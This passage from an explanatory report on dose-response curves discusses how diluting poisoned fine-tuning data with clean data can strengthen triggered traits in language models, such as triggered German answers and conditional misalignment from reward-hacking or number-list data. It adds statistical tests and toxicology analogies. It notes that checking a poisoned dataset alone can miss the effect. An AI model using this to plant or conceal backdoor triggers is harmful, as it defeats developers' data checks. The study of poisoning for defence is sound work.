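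*Homeopathic Learning* expresses the explanation as a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It predicts

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where:

- L is the expected fraction of the trait that the model shows on ordinary prompts containing the trigger, from 0 to 1.
- n_p is the number of trait-linked examples.
- n_c is the number of clean examples.
- q is how closely the clean task matches the trait-linked one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.
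- a is the strength of the penalty on linking the trait to the task. It has the same effect as a extra examples of the task without the trait.
- c is the strength of the penalty on linking the trait to the trigger, equivalent to c extra examples of the trigger without the trait. Because the trigger is a weaker feature, c is much larger than a.

The term c/n_p is large when there are few trait-linked examples, and c/(a + q n_c) is large when there are few matching clean examples. L is small in either case. The table uses the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 30,000 examples in total.

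| Trait-linked share | L if q = 1 | L if q = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At 100%, c/n_p is 0.05, but the other term is 1,500/50 = 30, so L is 1/31.05, or about 0.03. At 50% with q = 1, both terms are about 0.1 and L is 0.83. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape and didn't fit them to the results, so these values aren't predictions of the German rate.

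### Where the peak falls

The paper gives the position of the peak only for cases where a is much smaller than qN, N being the total number of examples. The general formula isn't in the paper, but it takes only a few lines to derive. With N fixed, n_c = N − n_p, and L is largest when

1/n_p + 1/(a + q(N − n_p))

is smallest. Setting the derivative with respect to n_p to zero gives

1/n_p² = q/(a + q(N − n_p))²

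Taking square roots gives a + q(N − n_p) = √q n_p, and therefore

n_p = (a + qN)/(q + √q)

With a = 50 and N = 30,000, L peaks at 15,025 trait-linked examples (50%) for q = 1 and at 10,067 (34%) for q = 0.25. If a is negligible, the proportion at the peak is √q/(1 + √q), which is the paper's result and never exceeds one half. If a is at least N√q, the general formula puts the peak at or beyond 100%, so L only rises with the trait-linked share.

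The researchers assume that the measured rate rises with L, but not that it equals L. Both should still peak at the same proportion. The two German peaks, at 30% and 35%, would correspond to q of about 0.18 and 0.29. Those values seem reasonable, but nobody has measured q separately, so they don't test the model.

The bird-name results are harder to fit to the model. In training sets of 5,000 examples, Gemma-3-4b-it, the smaller of the two language models, showed the persona most often when 8% and 15% of the data was trait-linked. A peak in that range requires q to be at most about 0.03, even though the clean examples resembled the trait-linked ones, with the same requests and also bird names in reply. Either q isn't a simple measure of similarity, or something missing from the model moves the peak.

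### How a curve depends on what stays fixed

L increases with n_p and also increases with n_c, as long as q is above zero. A peak appears at a fixed total only because each additional trait-linked example replaces a clean one. In an add design, with the clean data held constant, the formula gives a curve that only rises. Qwen3-8B's German answers followed this pattern when the researchers kept 100,000 clean examples and varied the rest:

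| Trait-linked examples | Answers in German |
| --- | --- |
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

The same model and trait therefore give a peaked curve when harmful data replaces clean data, and a curve that rises and levels off when harmful data is added to a fixed amount of clean data. The response depends on the amounts of both harmful and clean data, so the full relationship is a surface. An experiment that varies one proportion measures a single slice through that surface, and the direction of the slice can determine whether the curve reverses direction.

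When clean data is plentiful, the term c/(a + q n_c) almost vanishes and L depends almost entirely on n_p, which fits the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text fixed, so a loss of clean text can't explain the dip they found.

Toxicologists have the same problem with mixtures of chemicals, and they start by predicting the effect if the chemicals don't interact. ATSDR, the US agency that assesses the health effects of toxic substances, describes two ways to do this. Dose additivity treats each chemical as a dilution of the others, and response additivity adds up the separate probabilities of an effect. An effect larger than the prediction is synergy, and a smaller one is antagonism. Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2021), in *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, reserve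 "potentiation" for cases where a substance worsens another's toxic effect without having that effect itself, as piperonyl butoxide does with some insecticides. In the German experiment, neither dataset had any effect alone at 30,000 examples, so both forms of additivity predict 0% for the mixture, and 58.7% is clear synergy. Such a strong interaction would be unusual for chemicals. Martin and colleagues re-examined 388 claims of synergy or antagonism, and in most of them the dose needed for a given effect was within a factor of two of the additive prediction. Interactions can also vary with the ratio of the chemicals or the total dose, so a single mixing ratio is rarely enough to describe one. Jonker, Svendsen and colleagues (2005), in *Significance testing of synergistic/antagonistic, dose level-dependent, or dose ratio-dependent effects*, developed tests for both kinds of variation.

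### What the regression model doesn't explain

Without clean data, L can't exceed a/(a + c), or about 0.03 with the constants above, regardless of the number of trait-linked examples. Gemma-3-4b-it exceeded this limit. Trained only on trait-linked lists, it answered Michael in German 0% of the time after 15,000 examples, 4.7% after 30,000, between 54% and 84% after 100,000, and 100% after 200,000. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the size of the dataset as well as its composition. At 100% trait-linked data, Gemma's curve falls almost to zero with 30,000 examples but stays high with 100,000.

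The regression model also predicts that more clean data never weakens the effect. But with only 500 trait-linked examples, Qwen3-8B's average peak rate during training was 17% with 25,000 clean examples, 16% with 50,000, 3% with 100,000 and 1% with 200,000. These averages are rough because each comes from two runs, and another three runs with 100,000 clean examples averaged 21%. The researchers link the fall to batches, which the regression doesn't include. Batches are the groups of examples that training processes together, and in the larger datasets the average batch contained less than one trait-linked example.

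The formula also fails in an experiment where the number lists came from a model trained to be misaligned when the user was Michael. Training on 4,743 trait-linked and 95,257 clean lists led to misaligned answers 70% of the time, while training on 150,000 of each led to 26%. With the illustrative constants and q = 1, the formula gives 0.75 for the smaller dataset and 0.98 for the larger, which is the wrong order. Other values of the constants wouldn't help, because both counts are higher in the larger dataset and L rises with both.

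The effect also depends on the training algorithm. Gemma learned the German trait with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the size of each weight's updates, but not with plain gradient descent at any of three learning rates. The researchers therefore treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis. It accounts for the general shape of the curves, but a developer couldn't use it to calculate a safe mixture.

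### Testing a dataset on its own

A developer might check a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone and looking for bad behaviour. In the reward-hacking experiment, a developer who did this would have found 6.7% misaligned answers, barely more than in the untrained model, and missed the 15.7% that appeared once clean data was present. Testing the final mixture would reveal the problem only if some of the test prompts contained the trigger or something like it. A loosely similar system prompt that never appeared in training produced part of the effect, with 9.5% misaligned answers when 20% of the mixture was harmful.

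The type of clean data affects how likely this is to happen. When the researchers replaced the matching clean examples with common public datasets, the misalignment rate fell from 15.7% to 9.7% with general instructions and to 6.0% with mathematics problems. In the German experiment, general instructions had no effect without clean number lists. The risk should therefore be greatest when a developer combines several data sources for the same kind of task, and one has both a hidden problem and a recognisable format. *Homeopathic Learning* suggests that this could happen when developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones, but does not test it.

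In their summary, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe the finding as one about small models and datasets they constructed. They haven't tested pretraining, or full fine-tuning of larger models. The effect also doesn't occur with every harmful dataset. With risky financial advice, they found no case where a model needed clean data to become misaligned. Training on 1,500 of these examples alone led to misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time, and adding 30,000 general instructions lowered this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, as one would expect from dilution.

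Even there, clean data could conceal the harm, as it did with the insecure code that Dubiński and colleagues used. When the risky advice came with a system prompt calling the model malicious and evil, training on the mixture led to misaligned answers about half the time under that prompt, but at most 5.4% of the time without it.

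## Testing whether a curve really changes direction

Qwen3-8B's rate of German answers rose from 0% to 58.7% and fell back to 0%, a reversal that is obvious without a statistical test. But most reported dips and peaks in model safety are only a few points in size, and chance can easily produce changes that small. To show that a curve is U-shaped, an experimenter needs separate evidence of a fall and a later rise, and the most common tests don't provide both.

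### Trend tests

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, give an example small enough to check by hand. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that already had safety training and fine-tuned it on 500 or 1,000 more examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and the rest were revised to follow one of three sets of principles, which described a virtuous, a subordinate or a generic AI agent. The dose here is the amount of this fine-tuning data rather than of harmful data, but the statistics work the same way. Each model answered 240 harmful requests, and another model judged which answers were harmful.

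| Principles | No added examples | 500 | 1,000 | Trend p | First step p | Second step p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtuous | 3.8% | 9.6% | 6.2% | 0.268 | 0.017 | 0.237 |
| Subordinate | 3.8% | 26.2% | 21.7% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.285 |
| Generic | 3.8% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the dose had no effect. The trend column comes from the Cochran-Armitage test, which detects a steady slope in proportions. The test gives each dose a weight, multiplies the number of harmful answers at that dose by the weight, and adds up the results. For three equally spaced doses with equal numbers of answers, the weights are −1, 0 and 1.

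The virtuous models gave 9, 23 and 15 harmful answers, so the sum is 15 − 9 = 6. If the dose had no effect, the sum's standard deviation would be about 5.4, so the result is 1.1 standard deviations from zero (p = 0.268). The middle dose has a weight of zero, so its 23 harmful answers affect only the estimate of the noise, and the sum would still be 6 if there had been 100.

The trend test therefore doesn't show that the dose had no effect, and a test for any difference among the three rates gives p = 0.03. But the results don't establish a reversal, because the second step, from 23 harmful answers to 15, has a p-value of 0.237. If the harm rate rose and then levelled off, so that both fine-tuned models had a true rate of 7.9%, the second would still give at least eight fewer harmful answers than the first about one time in ten. Even the rise is uncertain, since its p-value of 0.017 is one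 of six in the two step columns, and multiplying it by six, a standard correction for multiple comparisons, gives 0.10.

The trend for the subordinate models is highly significant, although their harm rate fell from 26.2% to 21.7% at the second step. A significant trend shows that harm was higher at the top dose than at the bottom one, but the curve could still have changed direction in between.

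### Why a significant quadratic term isn't enough

Another common method is to fit a quadratic curve,

m(d) = α + βd + γd²

and report a turn if γ differs significantly from zero and the curve's turning point lies within the tested doses. This goes wrong with curves that level off, because a quadratic can't bend without eventually turning.

An experimenter who relied on the quadratic term would report a peak in the image-generator results from *No Safe Dose*, even though the measured unsafe rate rose with every increase in dose. On the four large datasets, the rate was 16.6%, 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4% at doses of 0%, 1.2%, 5% and 9.6%. The best-fitting quadratic, roughly 17.0 + 2.60d − 0.170d², peaks at a dose of 7.6% and then falls from 27.0% to 26.3% by the highest dose. If the only noise came from the sample of 10,000 prompts, the quadratic coefficient γ would be more than seven standard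 errors from zero.

In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) simulated many such cases. Under some realistic conditions, quadratic regression classified the curve y = log(x), which only rises, as an inverted U every time. It could also miss a real U shape even with unlimited data.

### Testing the fall and the rise separately

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, propose a stricter test based on the slopes at the two ends of the dose range. In a quadratic, the slope at dose d is β + 2γd. For a U shape between the lowest dose L and the highest dose H, the hypotheses are:

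- Null: β + 2γL ≥ 0, or β + 2γH ≤ 0, or both.
- Alternative: β + 2γL < 0 and β + 2γH > 0.

The experimenter fits the curve, calculates both slopes and their standard errors, and runs a one-sided test on each slope. The result counts as a U shape only if both tests are significant, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two. Running two tests requires no correction because both must be significant. Equivalently, at the 5% level, the experimenter can check that a 90% confidence interval for the turning point lies entirely within the range of tested doses.

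Lind and Mehlum illustrate this with the Kuznets curve, the idea that inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer. In data from 29 countries, β and γ were 2.77 and 2.89 standard errors from zero, which looks like strong evidence of a turn. But the downward slope at the rich end was only 1.85 standard errors from zero, so the p-value for the inverted U is about 0.03. They found seven articles in the *American Economic Review* since 2001 that used regression to identify such shapes, and none used this test. They think most published claims are probably still right, except where the turning point is close to the end of the data.

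However, this test still relies on the quadratic fit. For the four image generators, the fitted slope at 9.6% is about three standard errors below zero, again counting only the noise from the prompts, so the test would confirm the false peak. Simonsohn objects more generally that the method is valid only if the true curve is quadratic.

His alternative uses two straight lines, one for low doses and one for high doses. The null hypothesis is that the average slope is not negative at low doses, or not positive at high doses. The steps are:

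1. Choose a break point between low and high doses.
2. Fit a separate line on each side, without forcing the lines to meet.
3. Calculate standard errors that allow the noise to differ between doses.
4. Conclude that the curve is U-shaped only if the first line falls and the second rises, and both slopes are significant.

The lines don't need to match the true curve, since each one only estimates an average slope. Simonsohn chooses the break point with an algorithm he calls "Robin Hood", which moves it to give the weaker line more data and the stronger one less. He added the third step after Yair Heller, a reader, found a case where the test gave false positives about 20% of the time because the noise was larger on one side. Unequal noise could matter for training data too, since the clean models in *No Safe Dose* varied much more between seeds than those trained on 1.2% unsafe images.

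With the image generators, both lines rise wherever the break is, so the two-lines test correctly finds no peak. The test is less reliable in training experiments because they use few doses. With five doses, each line covers only two or three, and the average slope can hide a narrow dip at one dose.

### Contrasts, and a test with no assumed curve

An umbrella contrast compares the average responses at each dose without fitting a curve. It is a weighted sum of those averages, with weights that add up to zero and follow the expected shape. For a U with its lowest point at the third of five doses, suitable weights are 4, −1, −6, −1 and 4. The null hypothesis is that all five doses have the same average response. The alternative is that the average response never rises before the third dose and never falls after it, with at least one change.

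The experimenter calculates the weighted sum and divides it by its standard error. If the position of the lowest point isn't known in advance, the experimenter has to do this for every possible position and keep the largest result. Randomly reassigning the doses among the training runs many times, and repeating the search each time, shows how large that result tends to be by chance.

A significant contrast only rules out a flat line. Suppose five models have harm rates of 20%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The weighted sum is 80 − 15 − 60 − 15 + 80 = 70. Rates of 10%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 30% also give 70, although that curve never falls. To support a U shape, the experimenter needs two significant contrasts, one comparing the lowest point with the smaller doses and one comparing it with the larger doses.

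Hall and Heckman developed a test whose null hypothesis is that the curve never falls, whatever its shape. Zhang, Holden-Wiltse and colleagues (2013), in *A Strategy to Model Nonmonotonic Dose-Response Curve and Estimate IC50*, describe how it works. The experimenter sorts the observations by dose and fits a straight line to every stretch of consecutive observations above some minimum length. If b is the slope in one stretch, and Q² is the sum of squared distances of its doses from their mean, the test statistic is

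T = the largest value of −bQ over all stretches

Multiplying by Q makes short and long stretches comparable, since the standard error of a slope is proportional to 1/Q. A large T means some stretch falls steeply relative to the noise. To see how large T gets by chance, the experimenter simulates many datasets with the same noise around a flat line. A flat line is the monotonic case most likely to produce a large T by chance, because any real rise would make falling stretches rarer.

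Zhang and colleagues applied the test to an HIV drug that made one resistant strain of the virus multiply faster at low concentrations. The average p-value for that strain was 0.007. In simulations with little noise, the test detected a dip with only 20 observations. When the noise was five times greater, the average p-values for shallower dips were 0.08 and 0.11 with 20 observations, but all the average p-values were below 0.05 with 50.

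Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the curve falls somewhere. The test would also reject the null hypothesis for a curve that falls all the way, so claiming a U shape requires a second test for a rise. Sample size is also a problem in training experiments, because each observation should be a separate run. Li and colleagues had 12 runs at six doses.

### How toxicologists screen reported cases

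A review commissioned by EFSA used six checkpoints, which More and colleagues describe. A dataset passes each checkpoint if the answer to the question is no:

1. Could random variation around a flat line explain the pattern?
2. Could random variation around a monotonic curve explain it?
3. Could a single outlying dose explain it?
4. Is the change in either direction smaller than 5%?
5. Is the curve too steep to be biologically realistic?
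6. Does it have more or fewer than two directions?

The reviewers judged the first two checkpoints with statistical tests and the other four by looking at plots with confidence intervals. Of 179 animal datasets in which someone had reported or looked for a non-monotonic curve, only 10 passed all six checkpoints, and 36 passed five. In most of the datasets, the apparent change in direction probably came from one outlying dose.

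Another team reanalysed the data by generating 10,000 simulated versions of each curve and counting how many changed direction. The result could depend heavily on how they simulated the data. For bisphenol A and sperm count in rats, one version of the simulation gave a U shape and a steady rise a probability of 48% each, while another gave the steady rise 100%. More and colleagues conclude that none of the statistical methods is a gold standard.

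EFSA's 2021 procedure uses biology as well as statistics. If the curve turns at high doses, assessors set the safe limit in the usual way, because the limit depends on lower doses. If it turns at low doses, they check whether the measured effect itself harms the animal and whether other experiments support it. An early or intermediate change, such as a change in an enzyme level, counts only if it leads to harm. The equivalent in a language model might be a change in a probe's accuracy, which matters for safety only if the model's behaviour also changes.

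Some reversals are well supported. Caffeine makes rodents more active at low doses and less active at high ones, and researchers have identified different biological targets for the two effects. Plant toxins called tropane alkaloids lower the human heart rate at small doses and raise it at larger ones, so EFSA based its limit on the highest dose at which researchers saw no fall in heart rate.

Lagarde and colleagues used a decision tree. The first step is to exclude poor-quality studies and those with too few dose groups. The next step is a statistical test if measurements from individual animals are available, or a points score adapted from research on hormesis if they are not. The last step is to look for a biological mechanism, without which a curve remains "suspected".

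The score gives up to 5 points for the number of doses below the level where the response crosses back over the control value, and 1 point if the study located that level. Replication earns 3 points. A single dose that differs significantly from the control earns 2, and four or more such doses earn 16. Each dose also earns between half a point and 4 points for the size of its effect. Of the 148 curves, 82 scored above 12, which counts as at least moderate plausibility. Most of the available points therefore reward differences from the control, which a curve can have without changing direction.

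### The dispute over bisphenol A

Whether a curve appears to change direction can depend on the choice of test, as the argument over bisphenol A and the mammary gland shows. The data came from CLARITY-BPA, a US research programme that tested a wide range of doses on rats. The laboratories didn't know which samples came from treated animals. *A Combined Morphometric and Statistical Approach to Assess Nonmonotonicity* (2020) reported non-monotonic effects on the developing gland, using a statistical model that was a straight line with a sudden step between the doses of 25 and 250 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

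Health campaigners took this as proof that bisphenol A caused the changes. Their press note, *Health groups call on the European Parliament to protect children’s health*, emphasises a consistent pattern across more than 90 measurements.

More and colleagues objected that the researchers seemed to have placed the step where the data already showed a jump, which makes an ordinary significance test invalid. In a study with six dose groups, for example, the step could go in any of five gaps. If each position independently had a 5% chance of a false positive, choosing the best one would give a false positive 23% of the time. The tests overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

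They then reanalysed some of the measurements. A test for any difference between doses was significant for only one measure, the variation in the width of the gland's ducts (p = 0.03), and that result depended on the 25-microgram group alone. A straight line gave p = 0.76 and a quadratic p = 0.23. More flexible curves weren't significant either, until they were flexible enough to fit the noise. EFSA's experts concluded that there was no dose-response relationship, although they would reconsider if someone replicated the result or found a biological explanation for it.

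The criticism of the step function is convincing, but the other tests are weaker evidence than they look. A straight-line fit can't detect a rise followed by a fall, and a quadratic fit is poor at detecting a spike at one dose. Testing the measurements one at a time also ignores any consistency between them. On the other hand, the 90 measurements of the same glands are not independent, because an unusual group of rats could affect all of them.

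According to the Food Packaging Forum, supporters of the original finding also argue that researchers don't need mechanistic studies if the statistics are rigorous. *Chemical Effects on Breast Development, Function, and Cancer Risk* describes the mammary gland's non-monotonic response to oestrogen-like chemicals as well demonstrated.

*New insights into fetal mammary gland morphogenesis* reports an experiment on mammary glands grown in a dish. A low concentration of bisphenol A increased growth compared with untreated glands (p = 0.032), and a concentration 1,000 times higher reduced it (p = 0.016). This is a better kind of evidence for a change in direction than the step function, though results in a dish may not carry over to living animals.

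EFSA had doubts about the curve but still tightened its limit on bisphenol A. In *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*, Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023) rated effects on mammary tissue "as likely as not", and lowered the tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000 because of the chemical's effects on immune cells in mice.

### Testing the toxicity scores

The same two-sided approach works for the toxicity scores that Li and colleagues reported after fine-tuning and DPO. Each score is an average of ratings between 0 and 100 on 3,000 prompts. If the average is s, the variance of the ratings can't exceed s(100 − s), the value it would have if every rating were either 0 or 100. The standard error from the choice of prompts is therefore at most

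√(s(100 − s)/3,000)

The DPO scores of 26.88 and 29.34 on Toxigen have standard errors of 0.81 and 0.83. The standard error of the difference is √(0.81² + 0.83²), or 1.16, so the rise of 2.46 points is 2.1 standard errors. The table gives the fall from the score at 0% toxic text to the lowest score, and the rise from there to the score at 20%.

| Method and test | Fall | Standard errors | Rise | Standard errors |
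| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, Toxigen | 1.82 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning, RealToxicity | 2.22 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| DPO, Toxigen | 11.98 | 10.0 | 2.46 | 2.1 |
| DPO, RealToxicity | 16.65 | 16.1 | 2.95 | 3.2 |

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64 standard errors. Fine-tuning fails both tests on the rise, so its results don't establish a U shape. DPO passes both tests on both sides of the curve. Using the same prompts for every model probably makes the true noise even smaller.

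These figures overstate the evidence somewhat, because picking the lowest score after seeing the results exaggerates both the fall before it and the rise after it. If toxicity after DPO levelled off at 10% toxic text, there would be about a 3% chance of the 20% score being at least 2.46 points above the lowest score on the plateau, compared with 1.7% if the dose it is compared with had been chosen in advance.

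Another way to deal with this is to find the dose with the lowest score on one test and measure the rise from that dose on the other. The RealToxicityPrompts score is lowest at 10%, and from there the Toxigen score rises by 1.6 standard errors, just short of significance. The Toxigen score is lowest at 15%, and from there the RealToxicityPrompts score rises by 3.1 standard errors.

The points system that Lagarde and colleagues used would give the DPO curve on Toxigen 27 points, well above the 20 needed for "high" plausibility. The curve earns 4 points for having four doses below the control level, 16 because all four differ significantly from the control, and 7 for the size of the effects. The total would still be 27 if toxicity at the last dose had stayed at 26.88 instead of rising to 29.34, so the system doesn't test whether toxicity rises again.

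### Models as litters

All of these calculations leave out the variation between training runs. Toxicologists have a similar problem when they give a chemical to pregnant rats and measure the pups. Pups from the same litter share a mother, so they tend to be similar. If five treated mothers have ten pups each, the experiment has 50 pups but only five independent tests of the chemical. Treating the pups as independent makes chance differences between mothers look like effects of the dose. To account for this litter effect, researchers analyse litter averages or use a statistical model that includes the litter.

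Answers from one model are like pups from one litter, because they all share that run's chance effects. The variance of one model's score is

τ² + σ²/n

where τ is the standard deviation between training runs at the same dose, σ is the standard deviation between answers, and n is the number of prompts. More prompts reduce only the second term.

Li and colleagues' tables don't include τ. In *No Safe Dose*, it was about 2 points for the clean image generators. If τ were also 2 points for Li and colleagues' models, 3,000 answers from one model with a score of 27 would carry as much information as about 420 independent answers, and adding more prompts could never raise that above about 490.

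If each score is the average of the two runs at that dose and τ is 2 points, the DPO results look quite different:

| Test | Fall, in standard errors | Rise, in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxigen | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| RealToxicity | 7.4 | 1.3 |

The fall is still clear, but neither rise is significant. On Toxigen, the rise would stop being significant if τ were more than about 0.9 points. The evidence that some toxic text makes DPO work better is therefore much stronger than the evidence that too much of it makes the final model worse again. A developer deciding whether to remove all toxic text needs only the first finding.

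The value of 2 points is only a guess because it comes from a different kind of model. Two runs per dose are too few to show on their own whether the curve changes direction. Even if the dose had no effect, both runs at one dose would score lower than both runs at another dose one time in six. A test that only ranks the runs could therefore never find a significant difference between two doses. Under such a test, the DPO curve would lose the 16 points it received for significance, and its plausibility would drop from "high" to "low–moderate".

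The same problem affects the 240 answers per model in the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues. Their p-values show whether particular models differ, but not whether retraining at the same doses would give the same pattern. Dubiński and colleagues have stronger evidence in this respect that GPT-4o's answers about what it would wish for change direction, because they trained six models at each of the three doses they compared.

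## Fitting the curve and estimating the best proportion

A developer who keeps some toxic text in the pretraining data has to choose how much. The simplest choice is the tested dose with the lowest score. For the models that Li and colleagues trained, that was 10% with steering and either 10% or 15% after DPO, depending on the test. A fitted curve uses every score and can estimate the response between tested doses, but its lowest point depends on the chosen formula as well as the data.

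The Toxigen scores after DPO will serve as the example throughout.

### Fitting a quadratic by hand

In the quadratic m(d) = α + βd + γd², α is the response at zero dose, β is the slope there, and γ sets the curvature. Rescaling the dose to u = (d − 10)/5, which runs from −2 to 2, makes the arithmetic easier.

| Dose | u | u² − 2 | Score | u × score | (u² − 2) × score | Fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
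| 0% | −2 | 2 | 38.86 | −77.72 | 77.72 | 39.46 |
| 5% | −1 | −1 | 33.91 | −33.91 | −33.91 | 32.42 |
| 10% | 0 | −2 | 27.45 | 0 | −54.90 | 28.33 |
| 15% | 1 | −1 | 26.88 | 26.88 | −26.88 | 27.20 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 29.34 | 58.68 | 58.68 | 29.03 |
| Sum | | | 156.44 | −26.07 | 20.71 | |

Dividing the last two sums by the sums of their squared weights, 10 and 14, gives the slope and the curvature:

B = −26.07/10 = −2.607

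C = 20.71/14 = 1.479

The fitted curve is 31.29 + Bu + C(u² − 2), where 31.29 is the average score. Its slope is B + 2Cu, which is zero at u = 2.607/2.958 = 0.881. That corresponds to a dose of 10 + 5 × 0.881 = 14.4%, where the fitted toxicity is 27.2.

The same calculation puts the minimum at 13.7% for DPO on RealToxicityPrompts. For supervised fine-tuning, it gives 12.8% on Toxigen and 12.4% on RealToxicityPrompts. The four estimates aren't independent because they all start from the same base models.

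A quadratic is symmetric about its lowest point. If the fitted toxicity falls by 12 points between 0% and 14.4%, it must rise by 12 points between 14.4% and 28.8%, although the example has no scores for doses above 20%. Symmetry can also put the minimum in the wrong place. Suppose the true responses at the five doses are 20, 10, 12, 14 and 16, with no noise. The lowest is at 5%, but the best-fitting quadratic has its minimum at 10.6%, because it can't fall steeply and then rise slowly.

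Fitting three parameters to five scores leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating how far the scores scatter around the curve. That makes the noise estimate very uncertain, so a 95% confidence interval based on it has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with 1.96 when the noise is known.

### Curves that level off

The log-logistic curve is the usual monotonic choice in toxicology:

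m(d) = H + (Z − H)/(1 + (d/E)ⁿ)

This is the Hill curve from the image-generator study, rewritten with Z for the response at zero dose and H for the level it approaches at very high doses. E and n mean the same as before, so the curve has four parameters. Kappenberg, Duda and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance for statistical design and analysis of toxicological dose–response experiments*, point out that an experimenter needs at least as many doses, including the control, as the curve has parameters. With exactly four doses, the curve can usually pass through the average response at every dose, so the experimenter can't tell from the fit if the formula is wrong.

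In the example, a log-logistic curve with Z = 38.9, H = 27.9, E = 5.1 and n = 10 falls steeply and is flat from about 10% onwards. Its squared errors add up to 3.3, slightly less than the quadratic's 3.6, so a curve that never rises fits these scores about as well as one that falls and then rises. This agrees with the earlier finding that the fall is much better supported than the rise.

Brain and Cousens added one term to this formula in 1989 to allow a bump or a dip. Ritz, in *The Brain-Cousens hormesis models*, gives it in a form equivalent to:

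m(d) = H + (Z − H + fd)/(1 + (d/E)ⁿ)

The new parameter f is the curve's slope near zero dose. Weed scientists use a positive f for plants that grow better at low doses of a herbicide and worse at high ones. For unsafe behaviour that dips before it rises, f is negative and H is above Z. Setting f to zero gives the log-logistic curve again. E is no longer the halfway dose and has no simple meaning. The curve levels off at H only if n is greater than one, because otherwise the term fd grows at least as fast as the denominator.

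*Improved empirical models describing hormesis* (Cedergreen, Ritz and Streibig, 2005) replaces fd with f × exp(−1/dᵃ). This term starts at zero and approaches f as the dose increases, so f is the upper limit of the low-dose effect, and a controls how quickly the effect appears. The formula has six parameters, one more than the number of doses in the example. Experimenters often fix the value of a in advance because they have too little data to estimate it. The software that Ritz describes in *Cedergreen-Ritz-Streibig dose-response model for describing hormesis* offers values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

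If a is fixed, the result depends on the units used for the proportion. With a = 1, a dose of 10% produces 90% of the possible low-dose effect if the experimenter enters it as 10, but only 0.005% if it is entered as 0.1. The Brain-Cousens curve does not have this problem, because rescaling f and E offsets a change of units.

Both formulas need data from well beyond the dip, which the example lacks. A Brain-Cousens curve with H = 45 and E = 20 passes within 0.9 points of every score, and one with H = 100 and E = 33 passes within 1.0. The scores therefore barely constrain how toxic the model would eventually become. The minimum, however, only moves from 14.0% to 14.4%. Abbaraju, Robinson and Weiser (2023), in *Modeling Biphasic, Non-Sigmoidal Dose-Response Relationships*, had a similar problem with one of the five series in a biochemical experiment, where the highest doses didn't reach the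 far end of the curve. They couldn't get a reasonable Cedergreen fit for that series, and they warned that some of the Brain-Cousens parameters were uncertain.

### Splines and opposing effects

A cubic spline joins short cubic curves smoothly at chosen doses, called knots. It doesn't assume symmetry or a plateau, and its flexibility depends on the number of knots. A natural cubic spline, which continues as a straight line beyond the data, passes through every score if it has a knot at each of the five doses. In the example, its minimum is a toxicity of 26.4 at 12.7%, which is lower than any measured score. Because the spline fits the noise exactly, it leaves no scatter for estimating error.

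Local linear regression, another flexible method, estimates the response at each dose by fitting a straight line to nearby observations and giving the closest ones the most weight. Zhang and colleagues used it for the HIV strains whose growth changed direction, because the standard sigmoid fit did not converge for them. They caution that the method may need a moderately large sample.

It is also possible to build the curve from two monotonic effects that pull in opposite directions. According to More and colleagues, Conolly and Lutz explained four non-monotonic curves in toxicology this way. For training data, one effect is the extra toxicity of the base model and the other is the extra toxicity that post-training removes:

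m(d) = Z + gd − R × dⁿ/(Eⁿ + dⁿ)

The base model gets worse by g for each percentage point of toxic text. R is the largest extra reduction from post-training, and E is the dose that gives half that reduction. The curve reaches its minimum where the two effects have equal slopes. At high doses, the reduction levels off while the harm keeps growing, so this formula has no upper plateau.

Fitting all five parameters to the five scores would leave none to check the fit, but the base models give a separate estimate of g. Their Toxigen score rose by 8.1 points between 0% and 10%, so g = 0.81 if the rise is linear. With Z = 38.86, R = 27.5, E = 6.8 and n = 2.45, the curve passes within 0.3 points of every score and has its minimum at 12.5%. This is a plausible account of the dip, but fitting four parameters to five scores barely tests it. Measuring the base model at every dose would at least remove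 the need to assume a linear rise.

| Curve | Parameters | Beyond the tested doses | Lowest point | Toxicity there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | 3 | Rises ever faster | 14.4% | 27.2 |
| Log-logistic | 4 | Stays level | Flat from about 10% | 27.9 |
| Brain-Cousens, H fixed at 45 | 5 | Rises, then levels off | 14.0% | 26.8 |
| Opposing effects, g fixed at 0.81 | 5 | Rises steadily | 12.5% | 26.5 |
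| Natural cubic spline | 5 | Continues in a straight line | 12.7% | 26.4 |

The curves give similar estimates of the lowest toxicity but less similar estimates of the dose that produces it. Belz and Piepho (2012), in *Modeling Effective Dosages in Hormetic Dose-Response Studies*, found a much larger difference of this kind when they fitted the Brain-Cousens and Cedergreen formulas to 23 sets of plant data. In eight sets, the Brain-Cousens curve fitted clearly worse. Its estimate of the peak dose differed from the Cedergreen estimate by 3% to 1,768%, while its estimate of the peak's height differed by at most 23%.

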